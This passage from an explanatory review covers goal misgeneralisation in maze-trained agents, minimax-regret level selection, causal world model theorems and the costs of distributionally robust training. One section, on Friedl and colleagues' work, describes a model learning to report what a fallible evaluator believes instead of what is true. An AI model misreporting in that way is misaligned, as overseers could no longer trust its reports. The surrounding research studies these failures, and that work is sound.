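Regret-based selection did better. In Cheese in the Corner, every version generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret generalised correctly in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

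In the published settings for the two cheese environments, training took 200 million steps, with 128 steps per maze. Domain randomisation therefore drew about 1.6 million mazes, of which only about 16 were distinguishing when the share of such mazes was lowest. ACCEL drew about as many new mazes, and so a similar number of distinguishing ones, but it kept the mazes with high regret and made many edited copies of them.

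The results in Keys and Chests depended on the regret estimate. When the estimate used the agent's highest score so far as its benchmark, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. In a level with only three chests, an agent seldom opens many by luck, so its highest score there stays low and the level seems to offer little room for improvement. Selection therefore favoured the wrong levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL suffered more than Robust PLR because it also copied those levels.

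None of the methods reliably reached the minimax-regret solution. The researchers tested one trained agent per setting in a single maze layout, with the cheese in 122 positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed to reach it in certain positions.

### Is it the objective or the extra practice?

Regret-based selection and longer training on a fixed distribution both give the agent more practice in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents with domain randomisation for up to 1,500 million steps in Cheese on a Dish. When the share of rare levels was 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after the first 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based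 methods achieved in 200 million. These runs used three random seeds per setting.

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, neither longer training nor replay can help, because there are none to train on or replay. The researchers tested this case with a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese and the dish anywhere, or swap the numbers of keys and chests. Agents trained this way still generalised correctly. The designer didn't have to identify the distinguishing levels, but did have to provide an editor that could create them.

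Selecting levels by low score, as a worst-case objective does, produced agents that did badly even in ordinary mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with the negative of the agent's score in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes had unreachable cheese in most settings, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated non-distinguishing mazes. They also prove that a maximin policy can misgeneralise whenever some levels have a low best achievable score, because maximin does not reward doing better than that score on other levels.

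They did not test the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues, which is close to 0 for levels that the agent almost always fails. Choosing levels by this score could therefore leave out the mazes that a corner-going mouse most needs to train on, unless distinguishing levels appear early, while the mouse is exploring and sometimes finds the cheese by chance.

### Which goal the agent picks up

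When training doesn't determine the goal, the goal an agent learns depends on which features it learns most easily. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the observation is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, to make the dish easier to notice. With only one dish grid, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even when only a small share of training levels distinguished the goals. Adding more dish grids made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise, but affected the regret-based methods little.

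Brown and Young (2026) studied these preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, but did not test minimax regret. They trained 108 agents on images of 8 × 8 mazes, rewarding them for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, in 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs of objects.

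The agents' choices were consistent, although they had never had to choose between objects in training. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Brown and Young could also predict the preferences fairly accurately from the training sequence alone, by simulating how a few hidden variables would change as the agent learned.

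Agents often continued to value the features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object shared none of them. When the two objects did share a feature, the agents came to value it more, and valued the second object's other feature less than they would have if the objects had shared nothing. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agents' final preferences considerably.

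These results suggest that adding distinguishing levels late in training may not fully undo an early proxy goal, but the evidence is indirect. In the second stage, the 108 agents trained in mazes that contained only the new object, so nothing penalised an agent for still preferring the old one. A regret-based adversary would place both objects in the same maze as soon as the agent preferred the wrong one, if its level space allowed this.

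### When the levels or the rewards are missing

The protection from minimax regret depends on two assumptions, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. The designer must be able to generate distinguishing levels, even without knowing which levels those are, and the reward must be correct in them.

No choice of objective can remove the need for the first assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a training setting ambiguous if two rewards have the same optimal policies under every available training distribution. They prove that if the two rewards call for very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could return any policy that is optimal in training could return one that misgeneralises. This includes minimax regret over the same levels. For example, if the cheese is in the corner in every maze that the adversary can build, a policy that always goes to the corner has no regret in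 any of them.

Simulators can often produce a far wider range of situations than a fixed dataset contains, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to learned world models as another source. But an environment generator cannot supply every situation that matters. For example, if the designer never thinks of letting the cheese move, the simulator probably won't allow it.

The second assumption fails when the designer's reward is correct only in familiar cases. Suppose the program rewards the mouse for reaching the top-left tile because the cheese has always been there. A policy of always going to that corner then has no regret when the cheese moves, and minimax-regret training teaches the mouse to reach the corner in every maze. Methods that treat the written reward as uncertain, such as inverse reward design, address this error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave combining the two approaches to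 future work.

Friedl and colleagues analyse a case where the reward comes from an evaluator who can make mistakes. A model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The engineer is always right about the training examples but would miss subtle faults in some harder ones. In training, the model earns the same reward whether it reports the truth or what the engineer would say, so it may learn to do either.

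An adversary that finds the harder examples would not help, because the engineer would mark true answers to them as wrong, and regret calculated from that reward would favour the engineer's opinion. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible across all shifts reports what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. Adding examples that separate these two goals would then make this failure certain, when before it was only possible.

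This also limits an argument that Abdel Sadek and colleagues make for their approach. They expect more capable systems to be better adversaries, which would find or construct rare high-regret situations more reliably. But such adversaries would also be better at finding situations where the reward is wrong, and the agent would then train on those.

### Low regret under many shifts requires a causal model

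The corner mouse relies on a regularity that happened to hold in training. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know to do well when such regularities change. The paper describes the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, as when a disease causes a symptom. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the variables.

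A shift changes how variables get their values, for example by fixing one at a certain value or by swapping yes and no. It can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose well without further training. By the theorem, anyone who knows the agent's optimal policies for all these shifts can work out the complete causal network of the variables that influence the reward, including variables the agent never observes. The only exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the outcomes but never the expected reward.

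An agent's choices can reveal causes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent predicts whether a patient will have a symptom and earns 1 for a correct prediction. A drug causes the symptom with an unknown probability q. Under one shift, the patient receives the drug with probability r, and otherwise something prevents the symptom entirely. The symptom occurs with probability r × q, so an optimal agent predicts "yes" when r × q is above one half and switches from "no" to "yes" at r = 1/(2q). If it switches at r = 0.625, then q must be 0.8. An observer can therefore measure the drug's effect from the agent's choices without treating anyone.

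Past records alone might not contain this information. The symptom and the drug may appear together because people take the drug when they have the symptom. In that case, giving people the drug would not cause the symptom, and an agent that had learned only the association would switch at the wrong point and suffer regret. An agent that avoids regret under all such shifts must have learned whether the drug causes the symptom or the symptom leads people to take the drug.

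Richens and Everitt extend the result to imperfect agents. If regret is at most δ under every shift, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the drug example, a wrong prediction has a regret of |2rq − 1|, so with δ = 0.02 the agent may switch predictions anywhere between r = 0.6125 and r = 0.6375. The estimate of q then lies between 0.784 and 0.816. The approximate model can miss very weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, so knowing such a model is nearly equivalent to knowing low-regret policies.

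The theorem also implies that no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all shifts if the training data fit two causal explanations that call for different decisions after a shift. Training with a worst-case or minimax-regret objective would need data from some of the shifted conditions, or further assumptions about how the data arise, to distinguish the two explanations.

A correct causal model does not determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt assume that the reward is known and fixed, and Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent might adopt a different goal that matched this reward during training. A mouse could understand perfectly how every maze works and still go to the corner instead of the cheese. Low regret on the cheese reward in mazes with the cheese elsewhere would rule out this behaviour, but the theorem assumes low regret, and training has to achieve it.

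The original theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as diagnoses or predictions, and it requires the agent to be robust to a very large set of distribution shifts. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the first restriction, so the result also applies to a robot that moves objects or transforms products in a factory.

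Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They recover the probability P of any transition by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as seeing the transition at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals P, with an error of at most

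√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that is competent at long-horizon goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if its failure rate is substantial. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need one, because even optimal choices for such goals do not determine the transition probabilities.

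These results all describe agents that know which task or shift they face. A deployed system usually has to work this out from what it sees. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead studies agents that observe only their own history, so whatever they know about the world must be in their memory.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that low average regret can require an agent to have a predictive model if the average is taken over suitable tests. Each test is a bet on one of two outcomes. If the right bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, always betting wrongly loses 75% of the achievable success. An agent that loses only 3% can therefore bet wrongly at most 4% of the time. When the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, even an agent that bets wrongly three times in four loses only about 3%, so its bets are almost no evidence of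 what it knows.

The result also covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. To achieve low regret, an agent with a partial view needs a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a mouse that has only found cheese in the corner has not been tested on whether it can tell the cheese from the corner.

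## What robustness costs

A mouse that has learned to go to the corner rather than find the cheese causes no problem until the cheese moves, but the robust objectives that would have corrected it have drawbacks in every training run. They can lower average performance, need more data and magnify errors in that data. They also require the designer to decide how much the environment may change.

### Average performance

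Optimizing for robustness need not lower average performance when one available model is best in every situation considered. That model is optimal under the average-case, worst-case and minimax-regret objectives. Its regret is zero everywhere, so minimax regret selects only models that match it in every situation. The worst-case objective can still select a worse model, because all models tie if there is one situation where every model gets the lowest possible score.

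Optimizing for the worst case necessarily raises average loss when no model that is best on average is also best in the worst case. In Duchi and Namkoong's two-population example, suppose that 90% of the data lie at 0 and 10% at 10. The learner chooses one number x, and its loss on each observation is the squared distance from x, so the average loss is 9 + (x − 1)².

| Answer x | Average loss | Loss on the smaller population |
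|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 |
| 3 | 13 | 49 |
| 4 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |

Moving the answer from 1 to 2 lowers the smaller population's loss by 17 and raises the average loss by 1. Moving it from 4 to 5 lowers the smaller population's loss by 11 and raises the average by 7. The average changes slowly near its minimum, so the first steps toward robustness raise it less than the last ones. If the learner could see which population each case came from, it would answer 0 or 10 as appropriate, and there would be no trade-off.

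*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern in military planning. Making its placements 18% more robust reduced their quality under expected conditions by 10.7%, but most of that robustness gain required a reduction of less than 3%.

The loss in average accuracy also depends on the training method. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on the usual benchmarks. On Waterbirds, average-case training scored 97.3% on average and 62.6% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 90.6% but lost 4.6 points of average accuracy. DFR, which keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer, reached 90.2% on the worst group and lost only 0.3 points on average. Most of group DRO's loss there was therefore avoidable.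 On CelebA, however, DFR did worse than group DRO on both measures.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO affected majority accuracy differently on two versions of a dataset called Squares. On one version, it corrected about half of the minority cases but lowered majority accuracy. On the other, it corrected many minority cases and kept majority accuracy high.

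### Data

Robust objectives depend mostly on the largest losses, and a sample usually contains few of them. Duchi and Namkoong worked out how much this matters for their family of divergence balls, where the parameter k sets how strictly the set penalises large reweightings. With n training examples, the learned model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1)

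apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can do better in general.

| k | k* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 5 | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2,048 times as much |

For k of 2 or more, the error shrinks at the same rate as for an ordinary average. As k falls below 2, the exponent k* in the worst-case loss (m in the earlier formula) grows quickly. At k = 1.25 it is 5, so a loss 10 above the threshold counts 100,000 times as much as a loss 1 above it, and a few examples can dominate the estimate.

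These rates apply to the least favourable data. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the learned parameters eventually converge at the ordinary rate of 1/√n. They expect robustness to reduce typical performance only slightly when very large losses are rare enough.

In reinforcement learning, robustness can even reduce the amount of data needed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, counted the simulated transitions a planner needs to come within ε of the best achievable worst-case return. They assumed rectangular uncertainty sets and a simulator that can sample every action in every state. With S states, A actions, discount factor γ and a set of radius σ, the counts are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

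- Ordinary planning: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).
- Total variation set: SA / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε²).
- χ² set: at most SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is also the minimum when σ is about 1.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a total variation uncertainty set of radius 0.1 needs about a tenth as many samples as ordinary training, while a χ² set of radius 1 needs about 100 times as many.

The difference comes from what the adversary can do with each set. Under total variation, it can move a probability of up to σ from good outcomes to the worst state, wherever the agent is, so good and bad states have similar worst-case values. Shi and colleagues prove that those values differ by at most 1/(γ × max(1 − γ, σ)), which is about 10 in this example, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Sampling errors have less effect when the differences are smaller.

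A χ² adversary cannot create a new transition, but it can make a rare one much more likely. With a radius of 1, it can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of the transition occurring at least once from about 1% to 64%. An ordinary planner could often ignore such a transition, but robust planning requires knowing whether it exists, and a few thousand samples will probably not include it.

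The saving under total variation arises because the planner has a different objective, and an objective under which all states are nearly equally bad is easier to optimize. The saving does not mean that the robust policy is better in ordinary conditions.

### Mislabelled and corrupted examples

A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, because a good model predicts the correct label instead. An adversary that reweights examples individually therefore treats it as a hard case. In the earlier example, a model had a loss of 2.0 on the 10% of cases that were hard and 0.1 on the rest. Suppose that another 2% of the data are mislabelled, with a loss of 5. If the adversary can multiply any weight by up to 5, the mislabelled examples make up 10% of the total weight, and the worst-case loss rises from 1.05 to 1.54. If it can multiply weights by up to 50, it puts all the weight on the mislabelled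 examples.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested in *DORO* how far outliers explain DRO's poor results on real data. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and DRO was unstable and less accurate than average-case training. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had discarded 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. DRO was stable and accurate on the rest. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely hurt average-case training but made DRO much worse. The label-flipping result is the stronger evidence, because discarding a fifth of the data by loss also removes genuine hard cases.

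Their remedy, also called DORO, trims each batch before applying DRO:

1. The program computes the loss on every example in the batch.
2. It discards the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. It applies CVaR or χ² DRO to the rest and updates the model.

With ε = 0.02, the worst-case loss in the example falls back to about 1.07. The table shows test accuracies in per cent. Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the settings and the final model.

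| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 69.3 | 68.8 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ² DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ² DRO with trimming | 69.6 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

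Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, though in several by less than the margin of error. Average accuracy was still lower than with average-case training. On CelebA, overall accuracy was 95.0% with average-case training, 83.9% with χ² DRO and 82.2% with trimmed χ² DRO.

Trimming can also discard the groups it should protect. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a method that trims 2% of the data could remove all of them. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose and then fell as ε grew, peaking at ε = 0.5%, just below the smallest group's 0.8% share.

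*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the method because its training procedure has no convergence guarantee and its trimming rule can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) give an algorithm for group DRO with arbitrarily wrong labels. It is guaranteed to find a solution whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best, but the model is a single artificial neuron.

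Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended trimming to models that predict how long patients survive. The usual loss for such models compares patients with one another, so patients don't have separate losses to sort and trim. Their method alternates between adjusting two sets of weights, one that reduces the influence of suspected outliers and one that concentrates on the worst cases among the rest.

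The ranking scores here are the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with artificial outliers, a standard linear model scored 0.618 overall and 0.501 on the worst group. Plain χ² DRO scored 0.667 and 0.574, and the new method 0.684 and 0.613, so the robust methods improved the average ranking too. On a second dataset, FLC, the worst-group score rose only from 0.618 to 0.631, which is within the variation between runs, while the error of the predicted survival probabilities rose from 0.100 to 0.119.

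Worst-case training is sensitive to noise even when the groups are known. When Jo and colleagues flipped a random 30% of the Waterbirds training labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. Noise in the measurements has a similar effect. In the distillation experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that in 54% of ordinary training steps, the gap between the worst subject and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

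In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), giving more weight to high-loss examples when training a group of image classifiers beat both ordinary training and extra weight for randomly chosen examples, even with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled examples fluctuate during training, while those of under-represented cases stay high. If so, the harm from wrong labels depends on how consistently training selects the same examples. The result may not hold for the large reweightings that made DRO unstable on COMPAS.

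### How large to make the set

The uncertainty set should be large enough to include the shift that occurs, but not so large that training prepares the model for shifts nobody expects. In the military planning study, a radius below 0.2 left the ranking of plans unchanged, and beyond 0.5 each further gain in robustness required a much larger sacrifice.

A common statistical rule makes the set of distributions just large enough to contain the true one with high probability. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet and Shapiro, 2023) shows that this usually makes the set too large. The paper compares the extra loss that the set adds with the error from having a finite sample. The extra loss is negligible if the radius shrinks quickly as data accumulate, similar in size to the sampling error at one critical rate, and much larger than the sampling error if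 the radius shrinks more slowly. The common rule typically falls into the last case.

For a χ² ball, the extra loss is √(2ρ) standard deviations, and the sampling error of an average is about 1/√n standard deviations. These two quantities are equal at ρ = 1/(2n), which is 0.00005 for 10,000 examples. The radius of 8/9 in the earlier example adds 1.33 standard deviations, or 133 times the sampling error at that sample size. Blanchet and Shapiro recommend such large sets only to designers who expect conditions to differ substantially from those in the data.

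A designer can set the weight limit from the size of the smallest group to protect. Zhai and colleagues show that if the group makes up a share α of the data, CVaR with a weight limit of 1/α bounds its loss. On CelebA, α is about 0.008, which allows weights up to 125 times their original size, but the best worst-group accuracy came at a limit of only 4. The limit that guarantees the bound was far too high in practice, probably because of outliers and because each extreme reweighting relies on few examples.

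Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose the divergence and radius as an open question. They suggest splitting the training data into deliberately different validation sets, for example by label or by loss, and choosing the combination that performs best across them. This method uses differences within the data to represent future shifts, so it will underestimate a shift unlike anything in the data.

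The shape of the set can also reduce unnecessary caution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* compares distributions only by the losses of the available decisions under them, so differences that don't change those losses don't count toward the radius. The method did well in tests on inventory planning with extreme demand and on regression with outliers.

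Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the performance given up for protection the price of robustness, and proposed a way to limit it. The designer chooses a number Γ and protects against that many uncertain quantities taking their worst values at once, rather than all of them. Suppose a project has 200 tasks, each costing between 0.9 and 1.1 with an expected cost of 1. Protecting against every task reaching its maximum cost requires a budget of 220, which is 10% above the expected total. If the costs are independent and symmetrically distributed, the chance of exceeding the budget for a given Γ is at most e^(−Γ²/400). With Γ = 43, that chance is below 1%, and the budget is 204.3, only about 2% above the expected total. The bound may not hold if a common cause, such as inflation, raises all the costs together.

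Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target. The designer states an acceptable loss τ, somewhat above the lowest achievable on the training distribution P, and the program finds the model with the smallest number κ such that

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + κ × distance(Q, P) for every distribution Q

κ measures how quickly performance can deteriorate as conditions move away from P. In the earlier example, one model has losses of 0.1 on easy cases and 2.0 on hard ones, and the other has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Hard cases make up 10% of training, and distance from P is the change in that share. For a target of 0.40, κ is 1.78 for the first model and 0.44 for the second, so the program selects the second. For a target of 0.32, it must select the first, because the second has a training loss of 0.35, which is already above the target.

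Many designers will find it easier to choose an acceptable loss than to limit how far the distribution may move by some abstract measure of distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) adds that the constraint covers every distribution, not only those within a radius, and that the method avoids some of DRO's excess caution by not optimising for the worst case. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments in which robust satisficing generally beat robust optimisation when the researchers tuned both by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-out parts of the data.

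The two approaches can lead to the same decisions. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves that, for a seller pricing a product, every target corresponds to some radius and vice versa, although the matching pairs are hard to find. In such cases, the advantage of a target is that it is easier to choose than a radius, but a target set too generously still produces a needlessly cautious model.

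### How much regret helps

Minimax regret directly limits the loss of average performance. If the training distribution is a mixture of the situations in the set, a policy's average score is below the best training average by at most the policy's largest regret. In the first section's example with policies A, B and C, the minimax-regret choice, B, had a largest regret of 0.2 and lost 0.108 of the average score, while the maximin choice, C, lost about 0.60.

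Agarwal and Zhang showed that minimax-regret training can also need less data. However, it requires estimating the best achievable loss for every distribution, and that estimate is poor for small groups.

Minimax regret's protection against bad labels depends on the uncertainty set. If a fifth of the labels in some group are wrong at random, no model can predict which, so the extra loss cancels out of the regret. But if the adversary can weight individual examples, it can choose a distribution made up only of mislabelled ones. A flexible model that reproduces the wrong labels has almost no loss on that distribution, so the learner's regret is high unless it also fits the errors.

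Minimax regret makes choosing the set of levels easier in one respect, because impossible mazes add nothing to any policy's regret. But levels with irreducible regret can still stall training, and the designer also has to consider which policies are available.

### Average-case training on broader data

Many of these costs come from the adversary, so a developer may prefer to broaden or rebalance the data and then train on the average. Idrissi and colleagues' results with discarded data support this, and so does the method that Jo and colleagues propose. It fixes the weights before training:

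1. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content.
2. The program compares the training images with a small, correctly labelled reference sample from the rare groups, one class at a time.
3. Images that resemble the reference sample get more weight, and the model then trains once on the weighted average.

A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight, because it does not look like the waterbirds in the reference sample. With clean labels, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9%, about the same as group DRO's. With 30% of the labels wrong, it was 85.3%, 33 points higher than group DRO's. Average accuracy with clean labels was 92.7% for both methods, so the method lowered average accuracy as much as group DRO did, even though it uses no adversary.

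This works because somebody already knew which groups were rare and had collected correct examples of them. The goal misgeneralisation experiments show what happens without such knowledge. Domain randomisation needed about 10% of training mazes to have the cheese away from the corner, while regret-based selection needed far fewer. A designer who suspects that the cheese might move can place it elsewhere in a tenth of the mazes and train on the average, with almost no extra compute. A designer who has to guard against a thousand possible oversights cannot give each of them a tenth of the training data, unless a single maze can test many at once. An adversary is then worth its extra compute only if it finds the few that the agent gets wrong.
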